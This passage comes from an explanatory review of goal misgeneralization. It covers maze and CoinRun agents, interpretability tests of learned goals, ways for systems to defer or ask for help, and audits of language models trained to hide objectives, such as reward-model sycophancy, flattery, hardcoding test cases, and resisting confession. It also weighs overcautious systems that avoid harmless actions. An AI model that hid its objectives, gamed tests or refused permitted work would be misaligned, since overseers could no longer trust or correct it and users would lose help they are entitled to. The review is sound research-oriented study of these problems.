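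The experiments also differed in image resolution, object colour and network design. In the largest of the earlier mazes, an object covered only a few pixels of the agent's image, if it was visible at all. Brown and Young gave each square 16 by 16 pixels, which made shapes easier to distinguish. Their red and blue objects each used one colour channel, while yellow uses two. No experiment has varied these factors separately, so it isn't clear which of them reversed the preference.

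The rule has exceptions even within Brown and Young's study. The red-diamond agent relied more on colour than on shape because red and blue had higher fitted learning rates than the diamond. A rule such as "agents generalize by shape" is therefore too broad to predict what a new agent will do. "Agents pursue salient features" is safer, but it becomes circular if researchers identify the salient feature by looking at which one the agent pursued. Brown and Young avoid this by estimating salience from some agents and predicting the behaviour of others.

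### What a predictor would offer a developer

A reliable predictor would let developers compare training plans before running them. In the simplified example above, they would learn that an agent trained on red diamonds and then red crosses might still prefer the diamonds. They could then change the order, add mazes containing both objects, or at least test that pair before deployment. Langosco and colleagues also hope that knowing which proxies agents tend to learn would help developers decide which kinds of variety to add to training.

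Brown and Young's method needs a list of the features that might matter. They already had this list for their mazes because they had created all ten features. A CoinRun developer using such a method would have to list the right-hand end of the level, and a developer who thought of that could just move the coin. The method would be more useful when the list is long and there are too many combinations to test.

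The predictor also needs data from many trained agents whose preferences researchers have already measured. Researchers can afford to train hundreds of small maze agents, but not hundreds of large models. Developers might fit a predictor to small models and apply it to a large one, but Brown and Young tested only one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze. They also mention evidence from other work that much longer training may weaken the influence of salience and early goals. They eventually aim to understand the multi-stage training of frontier AI systems, which is much more complicated than one or two stages of maze training.

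Shah and colleagues asked researchers to take features that stay fixed in training, vary them in testing, and estimate what fraction cause goal misgeneralization. The maze studies can't supply that estimate because their designers chose a few features they expected to matter.

The predictor is hardest to build where developers can't measure the agent's goal. Brown and Young could check a forecast by putting two objects in a maze and watching where the agent went. In the code-checking example from *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, developers have no such test for bugs the engineer can't detect, so they couldn't check a forecast of how honestly the system would report them.

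## Can interpretability show which goal a model has learned?

Two systems can give the same answers throughout training but compute them in different ways. For example, one code checker might report its honest assessment of the code, while another predicts the engineer's label. If no behavioural test separates two goals, researchers can still look for a difference inside the network. Interpretability researchers do this mainly by studying activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output.

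People who work on distribution shift also look inside networks, usually to learn which features an output depends on. A claim about a goal needs more than that. To show that a maze agent pursues cheese, a researcher should be able to show that:

1. some part of the network represents where the cheese is;
2. the network uses this representation to choose its actions;
3. changing the representation changes the agent's behaviour as predicted, for example by sending it to a square with no cheese.

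Finding a representation is usually the easiest step and gives the weakest evidence about a model's goal. A maze agent, for example, has to represent walls even though it isn't trying to reach them. With the code checker, a researcher could look for a representation of the engineer's likely verdict and alter it. If the system's answers changed to match, that would be evidence that it predicts the engineer's verdict, even on code that nobody can grade.

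### Two proxies in one CoinRun agent

In the CoinRun agents, an actor picks the actions and a critic estimates future reward. The two learn together, and training uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor. Langosco and colleagues tested the critic on 950 images from different stages of the levels and found that it estimates high reward at the end of a level with or without a coin there. They also calculated how strongly each pixel influenced the estimates, and the end wall had at least as much influence as the coin.

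The critic therefore seems to assign a high value to being at the wall. In a typical run, its estimate peaked when the agent was just left of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. If the actor had learned the same proxy, the agent would have stopped at the permeable wall or come back to it, but it always ran through. Someone who examined only the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour. Langosco and colleagues add that this kind of mismatch could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true value of every situation.

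The evidence about the actor is only behavioural, because nobody located a representation of "right" in it or changed one to see what would happen.

### Finding the cheese in a maze network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, came closer to meeting all three requirements. They studied one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained on mazes where the cheese was always in the top right five-by-five squares. The agent's network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers.

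They first studied the agent's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the cheese was outside that region and the paths to the cheese and the corner split at a fork. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them, so "it learned to go to the corner" describes it poorly. A simple statistical model predicted which way the agent would go from three distances: the distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the cheese to the fork, and the path distance from the cheese to the fork. The model was right 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing the cheese. The straight-line distance mattered even after allowing for the length of the path. Straight-line closeness doesn't help an agent that has to walk round walls, so visual nearness itself seems to trigger the cheese-seeking.

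Mini and colleagues then examined the activations about halfway through the network, where they form 128 channels. Each channel is a grid of 16 by 16 numbers that roughly corresponds to the maze. They inspected the channels by eye and found 11 in which high values marked the position of the cheese.

To test whether the agent used these channels, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with those the network produced in a different maze. If the channels matter only because they encode the cheese's location, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing. Across 200 mazes, such replacements changed the agent's most likely action at the fork in 11 percent of cases, compared with 40 percent for replacements from mazes with the cheese elsewhere. The channels therefore affect the agent mostly, but not only, through the cheese's location.

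The researchers also edited the channels by hand. They set just one of the network's 32,768 activations at this stage, in channel 55, to a large positive value. The agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how reliably this worked, they calculated the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct path to a target square. Averaged over all the squares of small mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the target worked better than either edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways they hadn't found. The edits worked less well the farther the target was from the route to the top right corner.

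The researchers also tried changing all 128 channels at once. They computed a "cheese vector" as the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in a maze. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the corner drew the agent there, but subtracting it didn't keep the agent away. To repair this agent, a developer would want to increase cheese-seeking or reduce corner-seeking, but the edits meant to do this failed.

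Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on context, and that its representations of them are redundant and spread out. A sceptic could reply that an agent drawn to whatever cheese looks close has only reflexes, not a goal. That is a fair objection to saying the agent "learned the wrong goal", as if it had only one. But the researchers could partly predict which way the agent would turn, and could redirect it to places they chose. A description with several goals is still useful if it specifies when each one takes over.

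### Policies that people can read

Some researchers avoid the search by training a policy that people can read directly. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) describes a way to train a decision tree, a short list of nested yes-or-no questions, by reinforcement learning. One test used a small grid world where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree solved the task, but its questions showed that it had learned only to follow the wall and not step into lava, rather than to look for the goal.

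From reading the tree, the researchers predicted that the agent would fail if the goal or the lava moved, and tests confirmed it. After they retrained it with both in random positions, it solved the new layouts. They call the original failure goal misgeneralization, but the agent got stuck in the changed layouts instead of competently going somewhere else, so it looks more like a capability failure under Shah and colleagues' definition.

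This transparency comes with worse performance on harder tasks. In a simulated moon landing, the tree policy averaged −57, while an ordinary neural network averaged 241. Researchers can instead train a network and then fit a tree to its behaviour, but the tree may behave differently from the network it is meant to explain.

### Does a language model represent its goal?

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, applied similar methods to GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model receives a grid as text, reasons about it, and chooses one move at a time towards a goal square. The researchers argue that behaviour alone can mislead, because an agent may fail for lack of ability, and an agent with a bad goal may behave well when doing so serves its purpose.

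The model's moves became less accurate as grids grew larger and more maze-like, but mirroring or rotating a grid made no significant difference. When a grid contained a key but no door, the key was useless, yet the model picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games and that this association competes with the goal in its instructions.

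They trained probes, small classifiers that predict some fact from a network's activations. From the activations and a pair of coordinates, a probe predicted whether that square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. It was right for about 70 percent of squares. A simpler, linear probe was right for only 39 percent on medium-sized grids, so the model doesn't store this map in a simple form. Even in the largest grids, the probe's predicted positions for the agent and the goal were off by less than two steps on average.

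This map can help show whether a model made a wrong move because it lacked ability or because it wasn't heading for a goal. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9 percent were right on the decoded map. In those cases the model may have been heading sensibly for the place where it represented the goal. But a distorted map will make some bad moves look right by chance. Overall, the model's moves fitted the decoded map slightly less well than the real grid (82.5 percent against about 87). Arghal and colleagues attribute this to picking a single most likely square for the goal. The fit improved when they allowed several candidates, although this also makes a match easier.

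The researchers could also decode some of the model's plans. A probe correctly predicted the model's next move 66 percent of the time from its activations after reasoning, compared with 42 percent before reasoning and 25 percent for guessing. Longer plans were much harder to predict. The best probe got all of the next five moves right in 7.3 percent of cases, though guessing would almost never do so.

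The evidence that the model uses this information is thin. The researchers replaced its activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place. This changed the model's choices only when they replaced every layer at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the answer. It had no effect when they replaced a single layer at the kind of position where their probes had found the map. A probe can find information that the network doesn't use from that position. In the maze network, by contrast, editing one activation could redirect the agent.

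The probes also address a narrower question than which goal the model learned in training. The prompt told the model where to go, so they test how it represents a goal it has just received. Its detours towards useless keys are more direct evidence of what it learned in training.

### Auditing for hidden objectives

An auditor of a language model usually doesn't know which goal to look for. In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested whether people could find one anyway. They trained a model to seek high scores from the reward model, the program that rates a language model's answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Teams then investigated the model without knowing what its objective was.

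*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The auditing techniques included sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features that people can often label. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting which features were active. Another technique was to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own answer, which can reveal things it has learned not to say as an assistant.

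The exercise showed that an audit can uncover an objective the model conceals. But one model and four teams are too few to show how much interpretability contributed, and the same people can't repeat the search once they know the answer. Later benchmarks therefore use AI agents as auditors and compare their success with and without each tool.

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained some models on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and others on documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods of differing strength. An investigator agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers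 ran 16 audits for each combination of model and set of tools.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tools worked from outside the model and raised the success rate to between 52 and 58 percent. In these tools, a helper model wrote many varied prompts that, for example, asked the target to continue plain text or write the user's next message. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than chat.

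Tools that use the model's internals helped mainly with the easiest targets, which were the models trained on documents and then given the weaker training against confessing. On these models, the agent's success rate rose from 40.2 percent with chat to an average of 46.9 percent with the tools. On models with the stronger training, the tools did slightly worse than chat. One tool, which tried to push the model's activations towards honesty, cut overall success to 22.3 percent because the model began to admit to faults it didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

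In one case, the target was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. Using chat alone, the agent uncovered this in 1 of 16 runs. With sparse autoencoders, it saw features related to AI governance, asked about policy, and succeeded in 8 runs. With two of the tools that used a helper model, it succeeded in 15. In another case, the target cheated by hardcoding test cases. The autoencoder pointed to competitive programming, but the agent still asked generic coding questions. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a gap between tool and agent, and think it may narrow as agents improve.

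The comparison isn't quite even, because the helper could write prompts around a hint from the investigator, while the autoencoders and some of the other internal tools used the same 50 generic prompts. Also, many of the 14 behaviours are habits rather than goals, so an auditor who notices that a model flatters people hasn't necessarily identified its goal.

### Information the model doesn't use

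An audit can also overstate how useful an interpretability tool is if asking the model would have revealed the answer. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) control for this in *Pando*. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of those facts. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation based on other facts, and some to give no explanation.

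An AI predictor received ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with one extra source of information, and predicted the other 90. The table shows its average accuracy in percent, with a margin of error of about two points.

| Extra information | No explanation | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
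| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Simple gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |

Relevance patching and simple gradients, which estimate how much each part of the input affects the decision, helped by about three to five points when the models' explanations were missing or false. The logit lens, which translates activations from the middle of the network into words, didn't reliably help, and neither did sparse autoencoders. When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any internal tool.

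To find out why, Zhong and colleagues checked what each tool's scores depended on. Whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule accounted for more than half of the variation in relevance patching scores, but about 2 percent of the variation in logit lens scores. Another 47 percent of the variation in logit lens scores came from which fact it was. The logit lens showed how the model represented the question, but very little about how it decided.

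This confirms the worry about probes, but it also suggests that researchers can address it by favouring methods that track how inputs affect the decision, and then testing the result by intervening. The accuracy figures also understate the gain from relevance patching, which improved the predictor's score for naming the right facts by almost 17 points. Much of that advantage didn't carry over to accuracy because the predictor still had to work out the exact thresholds in the rule.

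### Are planted objectives too easy to find?

All of these audits look for behaviours that researchers planted, usually through brief extra training on one theme. Such training may leave unusually clear traces. Szablewski and colleagues tested this by training 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Any difference in how easy the quirk was to find with a given tool should then come mostly from the training method.

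One of the researchers' tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An investigator using it identified the quirk 41.1 percent of the time on average. The figure was about 11 percent when the researchers instead added the quirk to the data of a normal stage of the model's original training, which is more realistic. It was 16.3 percent for models that learned the quirk from another model's answers. Mixing unrelated text into the extra training had no consistent effect.

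A tool's high score on one set of planted behaviours is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on another. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), the oracle beat earlier internal tools on every test of secret-keeping and matched or beat the best outside methods on two of three. When Szablewski and colleagues tested the same kind of tool, it ranged from useful to nearly useless depending on how they had trained the target model. Their strongest results also generally required comparing the model with a version from before that training, which an auditor of a real system may not have. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which also evaluates tools on planted behaviours, says it is unclear whether gains on these behaviours carry over to natural ones.

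Defenders of planted behaviours can answer that only these cases let researchers check an auditor's conclusion against a known truth. Zhong and colleagues also argue that negative results are informative, because a tool that fails in a simple, favourable setting is unlikely to succeed in a harder one. Szablewski and colleagues found that having one model learn a quirk from another produces harder tests with few resources. But their models had only about a billion parameters and their quirks were harmless, so these results don't show how hard it would be to find an unintended goal that a large model had learned on its own.

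This objection mostly doesn't apply to the maze network, because nobody planted its tendency to go to the corner. But Mini and colleagues already knew the two likely goals when they began examining the network's internals, and they could check each edit by watching where the agent went.

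## When should a system defer because its goal is ambiguous?

If researchers can't tell which goal training has produced, they could try to build a system that doesn't settle on one. In a new situation, it would work out the best action under every goal that fits its training record. If the same action is best under all of them, the system would take it. Otherwise, it would defer by asking a supervisor or taking a safe fallback action such as stopping.

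Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered surface, but in deployment there is a vase on the surface. Nothing in the robot's training shows whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral, so someone has to give the robot that information.

### When is asking worth the cost?

Suppose a CoinRun agent is in a level with the coin in the middle and has time to pursue only one goal. Pursuing the right goal earns a reward of 10, and pursuing the wrong one earns 0. The agent assigns probability p to the coin being the right goal and 1 − p to the right-hand end. Asking a supervisor reduces the reward by c and always gives the agent the right answer.

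- Acting on the likelier goal earns 10 × (the larger of p and 1 − p) on average.
- Asking earns 10 − c.

Asking is therefore better when c is less than 10 times the smaller of p and 1 − p. The table uses c = 1 and adds a case where pursuing the wrong goal does damage.

| p | Reward for the wrong goal | Average if the agent guesses | Result if it asks | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 9 | Ask |
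| 0.95 | 0 | 9.5 | 9 | Act |
| 0.95 | −100 | 4.5 | 9 | Ask |

The arithmetic is easy once the agent has a value for p, but the training data can't provide one. Both goals predict the training rewards equally well, so under Bayes' rule their relative probability doesn't change, even after 100,000 levels. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent also never calculates p. It learns a single policy, which may assign a high probability to running right.

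### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to calculate how likely different goals are. A designer usually writes a reward function with particular training situations in mind, so the paper's robot treats the function as evidence of what the designer wants, rather than the definition of it.

In their model, a list of features φ describes what happens on a route, such as how many squares of grass it crosses, and a list of weights w gives the value of each feature. The designer writes down weights w̃. The robot works out φ̃, the average features it would produce by following w̃ in the training environment, and then calculates

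P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the prior probability that the designer wants w, and β is how good the robot assumes the designer is at writing reward functions. Z(w) corrects for how well the designer's other possible reward functions would have done.

If the training map contains no lava, the lava entry in φ̃ is zero whatever reward function the designer wrote, so the weight on lava drops out of the calculation. If the prior also treats the weights as independent, the robot's uncertainty about lava doesn't change.

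The robot then has to use this uncertainty when it plans. Suppose a direct route crosses one square of lava and is worth 10 plus the unknown value of lava, while a detour is worth 8. If lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10, the direct route is worth 10 on average, so a robot that maximizes the average drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot choose the route whose lowest reward across several sampled reward functions is highest. This robot takes the detour, because the direct route could be worth 0. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the general aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the sampled functions.

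Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, but 5 percent of the test map was lava. Robots that used it entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally.

Another version of Lavaland comes closer to goal misgeneralization. The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, so a reward based on either would have produced the same behaviour. In the test, some squares registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The literal robot sometimes headed for these squares, while the cautious one went to a square that both sensors identified as the target.

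The hardest versions gave the robot 50 raw measurements per square and no feature for lava. The method still helped, though all the robots did much worse when the reward depended on a terrain classifier that could mistake lava for the target.

Inverse reward design was meant for reward functions that are wrong about situations the designer forgot. In goal misgeneralization the feedback is correct, but training also leaves some situations uncovered. The method would be difficult to apply to CoinRun. The robot in Lavaland plans with an explicit reward function, and the prior has to include something close to the true one. A CoinRun agent learns a policy from pixels, without being given a list of features that might matter.

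### Training models to disagree

A simple way to represent several possible goals is to train an ensemble of neural networks with different random seeds and have the system ask for help when they disagree. But the networks share an inductive bias, which can lead them to learn the same wrong goal. The CoinRun agents of Langosco and colleagues failed in the same way across seeds, so an ensemble of them would mostly have chosen the same action, running right, and would seldom have asked for help.

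Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, therefore train a model to contain disagreement. Their method, DivDis, uses one network with several output layers, called heads. Every head has to fit the labelled training data. The heads also make predictions on unlabelled data from the new setting, and training pushes these predictions towards being statistically independent. The method minimizes

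Σ (training loss of each head) + λ₁ × Σ (mutual information between each pair of heads) + λ₂ × Σ (gap between each head's label frequencies and the expected ones).

Mutual information measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's. Rewarding disagreement instead would work badly, because a head that always gave the opposite answer to its partner would still rely on the same feature. The last term stops a head from giving every new input the same label.

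Next, a person labels a few of the inputs on which the heads disagree most, and the method keeps the head that gets the most of them right. If one head has learned to recognize cows and another grass, a single labelled picture of a cow in a desert can be enough to choose between them.

Lee and colleagues tested this on a version of the waterbird pictures in which every waterbird in training was over water and every landbird over land. The table gives accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background for models with two heads or two networks.

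| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Ordinary ensemble, keeping the better network | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

Choosing between two ordinary networks hardly helped, presumably because both had learned the background. DivDis also did better with 4 labelled pictures from the new setting than two other methods did with 128. One of those methods was the last-layer retraining of Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson.

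In another test, each input showed a handwritten digit beside a picture of a car or a truck, and in training the digit and the vehicle always matched. One head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle, and one label was enough to pick the head that used the vehicle. A person who knew the intended task could also have picked it without any new labels, by looking at heat maps of the image regions that mattered to each head.

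An invariance method can't reject a feature that predicts the label perfectly in every training environment. DivDis addresses this by using data from outside the training set, first unlabelled inputs for which the two features predict different labels, and then a few labels. Developers without access to the new setting can't use it. Its results also varied, and on a standard dataset of celebrity photographs its worst-group accuracy was only 55.0 percent. That was the best of four methods when Lee and colleagues tuned them without group information, but another method reached 81.1 percent when tuned with it.

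### One question about the coin

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried a similar approach in *CoinRun*. They trained an agent on the usual levels, with the coin at the right, then let it explore 50 levels with the coin elsewhere and no reward information. An algorithm called ACE compared the new images with the rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

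The researchers used these functions in two ways. A "prudent" agent maximized the average of the two functions. For the other agent, a person looked at two images, each showing a situation that a different function scored highly, and picked the one that showed the intended goal. That agent then trained for 100,000 steps in levels with moved coins, using the matching function as its reward.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
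|---|---|
| Keeps moving or jumping right, ignoring the screen | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Prudent agent | 65.42% |
| Agent with one human answer | 71.70% |

The ordinary agent collected few more coins than an agent that ignored the screen. The prudent agent, which received no human answer, did about 6 points better than the ordinary agent, and the agent that received an answer did about 6 points better than the prudent one. In one level, the agent with the answer jumped back for a coin it had passed, while the ordinary agent kept jumping against the wall.

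These results need some caution. ACE is a proprietary algorithm from Aligned AI, the company Armstrong belonged to, and the description is too brief for others to reproduce the algorithm. The agent that received the human answer still missed the coin in 28 percent of levels, and Armstrong and colleagues don't report how often it died and how often it ran past the coin. It also had to explore the new levels before anyone told it the goal, which is harmless in a video game but could be dangerous with a robot.

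### Can a system be too cautious?

A robot that avoids everything uncertain also avoids good things. In the lava example above, the cautious robot would have taken the detour even if the unfamiliar square had been gold worth 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise this objection to their own method, noting that their robot would avoid "a giant pot of gold".

The problem gets worse as the number of possible goals grows. Suppose each candidate goal has a 1 percent chance of ruling out a harmless action, independently of the others. The chance that at least one rules it out is about 10 percent with 10 candidates and 63 percent with 100. A large network can represent an enormous number of functions that fit its training data, and for almost any new input some of them will produce a strange output. A system that acted only when they all agreed would hardly ever act.

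Designers can relax the rule by weighting the candidate goals by how likely each one is. In the earlier calculation, an agent that is 95 percent sure acts on its guess if a mistake would do little harm and asks if it would do a lot. The risk is that an unlikely goal turns out to be the intended one.

The system can also learn from the answers it gets. If it starts with about 1,000 equally likely goals, and each yes-or-no answer rules out half of those that remain, ten questions are enough to leave one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be essential for this reason. But real questions won't split the goals so evenly, and the answers can't identify a goal that wasn't on the original list.

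Lee and colleagues instead shorten the list by treating two functions as the same if they give identical answers on all the available unlabelled inputs. The system then doesn't have to ask about differences that don't appear in that data, though those differences could still matter later.

### Can a CoinRun agent tell when to ask?

All these methods build alternatives into the system. It would take less work to use signs of uncertainty in an already trained agent to decide when it should ask for help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this with two CoinRun agents in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). The "weak" agent had trained with the coin at the right-hand end. The "expert", a stand-in for a human supervisor, had trained with the coin in random places.

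The weak agent played 1,000 levels with moved coins. At each step, a rule determined whether it acted on its own or asked for help. If it asked, the expert chose that one action, and control then returned to the weak agent. Trinh and colleagues compared the rules by the reward each achieved at a given help rate (the percentage of steps on which the agent asked), without penalizing requests for help.

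They began with five measures of the weak agent's uncertainty about its next action, such as the probability it assigned to its most likely action. They used training levels to set the thresholds for deferring. For example, the agent might defer when that probability was in the lowest 20 percent of values from training, which meant deferring on roughly 20 percent of steps.

All five rules did better than no help, even when the agent rarely asked for it, and they did not differ significantly from each other. But most requests came too late. The agent rarely asked when it reached the coin and asked most often at the right-hand wall, after it had run past the coin. Help at that point would be useless in a task where the first mistake does the damage.

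This pattern makes sense if the agent is uncertain about its actions and not its goal. An agent that has learned to run right has a clear next move when it passes a coin. Its next move becomes unclear only at the wall, where the level would have ended in training.

Trinh and colleagues then looked for unusual inputs instead, using Deep SVDD, which learns to map familiar inputs into a small sphere and treats distance from its centre as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. They applied it both to the game image and to the weak agent's features, the numbers in the network just before its output. Using the features worked clearly better than the uncertainty measures, while using the image worked only slightly better, possibly because a coin covers so few pixels.

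However, neither version beat an agent that asked for help at random, with the same probability at every step. Random asking did much better than the five uncertainty measures and about as well as Deep SVDD. Trinh and colleagues suspect it worked because it spread the requests over the whole level, so the expert often stepped in before the agent had passed the coin. The requests based on the agent's features were also spread out, but the researchers found no link between those requests and the coin.

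### What the best possible rule would do

Random asking might have been hard to beat because no rule could do much better. To test this, Trinh and colleagues trained two rules directly on levels with moved coins, using trial and error to learn when the expert's help was worth having. They call these rules "skylines" because they show how high performance could go. A developer normally couldn't train one, since training requires access to the situations the agent will face after deployment.

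One skyline received the game image and the other received the weak agent's features. Both performed far better than every other rule, and better than the expert playing alone, but they deferred to the expert at different times.

| What the skyline received | Help rate with a coin present | Help rate with no coin present |
|---|---|---|
| Game image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Weak agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

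The skyline given the image consistently deferred to the expert when a coin appeared in the middle of a level, and never when there was no coin. The skyline given the agent's features deferred less often when a coin was present. It tended to defer near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be, so the expert could guide the agent to the right landing place.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the weak agent's features don't represent the coin. If the coin is missing from the features, retraining the last layer won't be enough to repair a CoinRun agent. The evidence is indirect, though, because the features might contain faint information about the coin that the skyline never learned to use, and nobody tested this with a probe.

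If the conclusion is right, no rule that uses only these features can detect that the coin has moved, and the agent lacks the information to detect that its goal is ambiguous.

### Leaving the expert in control

Plaut reports results from a follow-up by Czempin and colleagues, a 2026 paper that was still under submission. They changed the setup so that after a request, the mentor keeps control for the rest of the level. They also changed random asking so that the agent decides at the start of each level whether to hand over control.

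The agent did best under either of two simple rules. It could ask for help when the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold, or it could ask with a fixed probability at every step, which had been the random baseline in the earlier experiment. Neither an ensemble nor Deep SVDD beat asking at random. Plaut suggests that researchers designed such detectors for larger changes than a small yellow object in a new place.

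The threshold rule probably improved because late requests became more useful. A request at the wall achieves little when the expert controls only one step at a time, but an expert that keeps control can walk back and collect the coin.

The fixed-probability rule works because unsolved levels take longer. If the agent has a 1 percent chance of asking for help at each step, it will ask at least once in 39 percent of levels that last 50 steps and in more than 99 percent of those that last 500. An agent stuck at the wall therefore almost always gets help, while one that gets the coin quickly, and so seldom needs help, often finishes without asking.

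Plaut points out that this rule works only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If touching the wall killed the agent, waiting for signs of failure would be a bad strategy. He proposes that version of the game as a better test and describes the results so far as moderate at best.

### What can theory guarantee?

Most learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees try every kind of action sooner or later, so they depend on mistakes being recoverable. Plaut gives a simple case where recovery is impossible. An agent has two actions, one leading to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other to a reward of 0 forever. The agent has no information about which is which, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result.

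The problem changes when the agent can ask a mentor who knows the answer. Plaut and his colleagues developed this approach in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) and *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025). Their agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm. When its situation is too different from those it has experienced, it asks the mentor, who demonstrates the right action.

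The 2025 theorem concerns two totals over T steps:

- the number of requests for help;
- the regret, which here means the gap between the agent's expected reward and the mentor's, not the gap from the best possible policy.

Under this result, both totals grow more slowly than T, even if some mistakes are permanent and the agent can never start over. Suppose the number of requests grew like the square root of T. The agent would ask 100 times in its first 10,000 steps, or 1 percent of the time, and 1,000 times in its first million, or 0.1 percent. Over time, it would perform almost as well as its mentor while asking less often.

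The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- **Local generalization.** What the agent learns in one situation has to carry over to similar ones, and it may become less reliable as the situations grow less alike.
- **Exact distances.** The agent has to measure perfectly how similar two situations are. Plaut calls this unrealistic.
- **Learnability.** The set of policies the agent considers can't be too flexible, which the theorem expresses through standard measures such as the VC dimension.
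- **A mentor.** Somebody has to be available whenever the agent asks, and the guarantee is only as good as that person's decisions.

The CoinRun experiments show why the measure of similarity matters. Two levels that differ only in the coin's position look almost the same but require different behaviour, so a suitable measure would place them far apart. Deep SVDD's measure apparently didn't, and rules that used it to decide when to ask for help did no better than chance. Plaut argues that the agent needs only some way to recognize unfamiliar situations, but leaves open whether standard detectors provide one.

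Liaw and Plaut (2026) study an agent without a mentor. At each step, the agent either follows the policy it learned in training or takes a fallback action that always gives a reward of 0. The learned policy works in familiar situations but might do enormous damage in unfamiliar ones. The agent has to use the policy to find out what reward it gives.

To make progress possible, they assume that reward can't fall too suddenly as situations become less familiar. If the policy's reward is 1 in a fully familiar situation and can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, it is at least 0.2 at a distance of 0.4 but could be −5 at a distance of 3. Their agent explores a region around the familiar situations, stops using the policy where it has proved harmful, and always takes the fallback action outside that region. Its regret, this time measured against the best possible policy, also grows more slowly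 than T. But the theorem requires situations to be drawn independently from a fixed distribution, which may not hold in practice.

### Giving language agents the option to quit

Researchers could train an expert for CoinRun, but most tasks people give language models have no such expert. Bonagiri and colleagues therefore tested a simpler kind of deference in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025). They told language models with access to tools, such as a web browser, that they could abandon a task.

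Twelve models attempted each of ToolEmu's 144 multi-step tasks with the standard instructions alone, with a short addition, and with a detailed addition. The short addition allowed the model to quit at any time. The detailed one required it to quit if, for example, it couldn't rule out bad consequences or needed more information about what it should be doing. A language model graded every attempt from 0 to 3 for both safety and helpfulness.

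| Addition to the instructions | Average change in safety | Average change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Short | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| Detailed | +0.40 | −0.03 |

The gain was larger for the proprietary models, at 0.64 on average, though some of them also lost more helpfulness. On these tasks, caution reduced helpfulness much less than the pot of gold example might suggest.

But it isn't clear that quitting caused the improvement. The detailed instructions also told the models to think about danger, and the experiment didn't test a safety warning without the option to quit. It also used only one benchmark. Only part of the detailed instructions concerned an unclear goal, and a model that refuses to delete a file because deletion is risky may have understood its goal. The result is therefore better evidence that models can respond to risk than that they can recognize ambiguity.

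### Unfamiliar inputs and disagreeing goals

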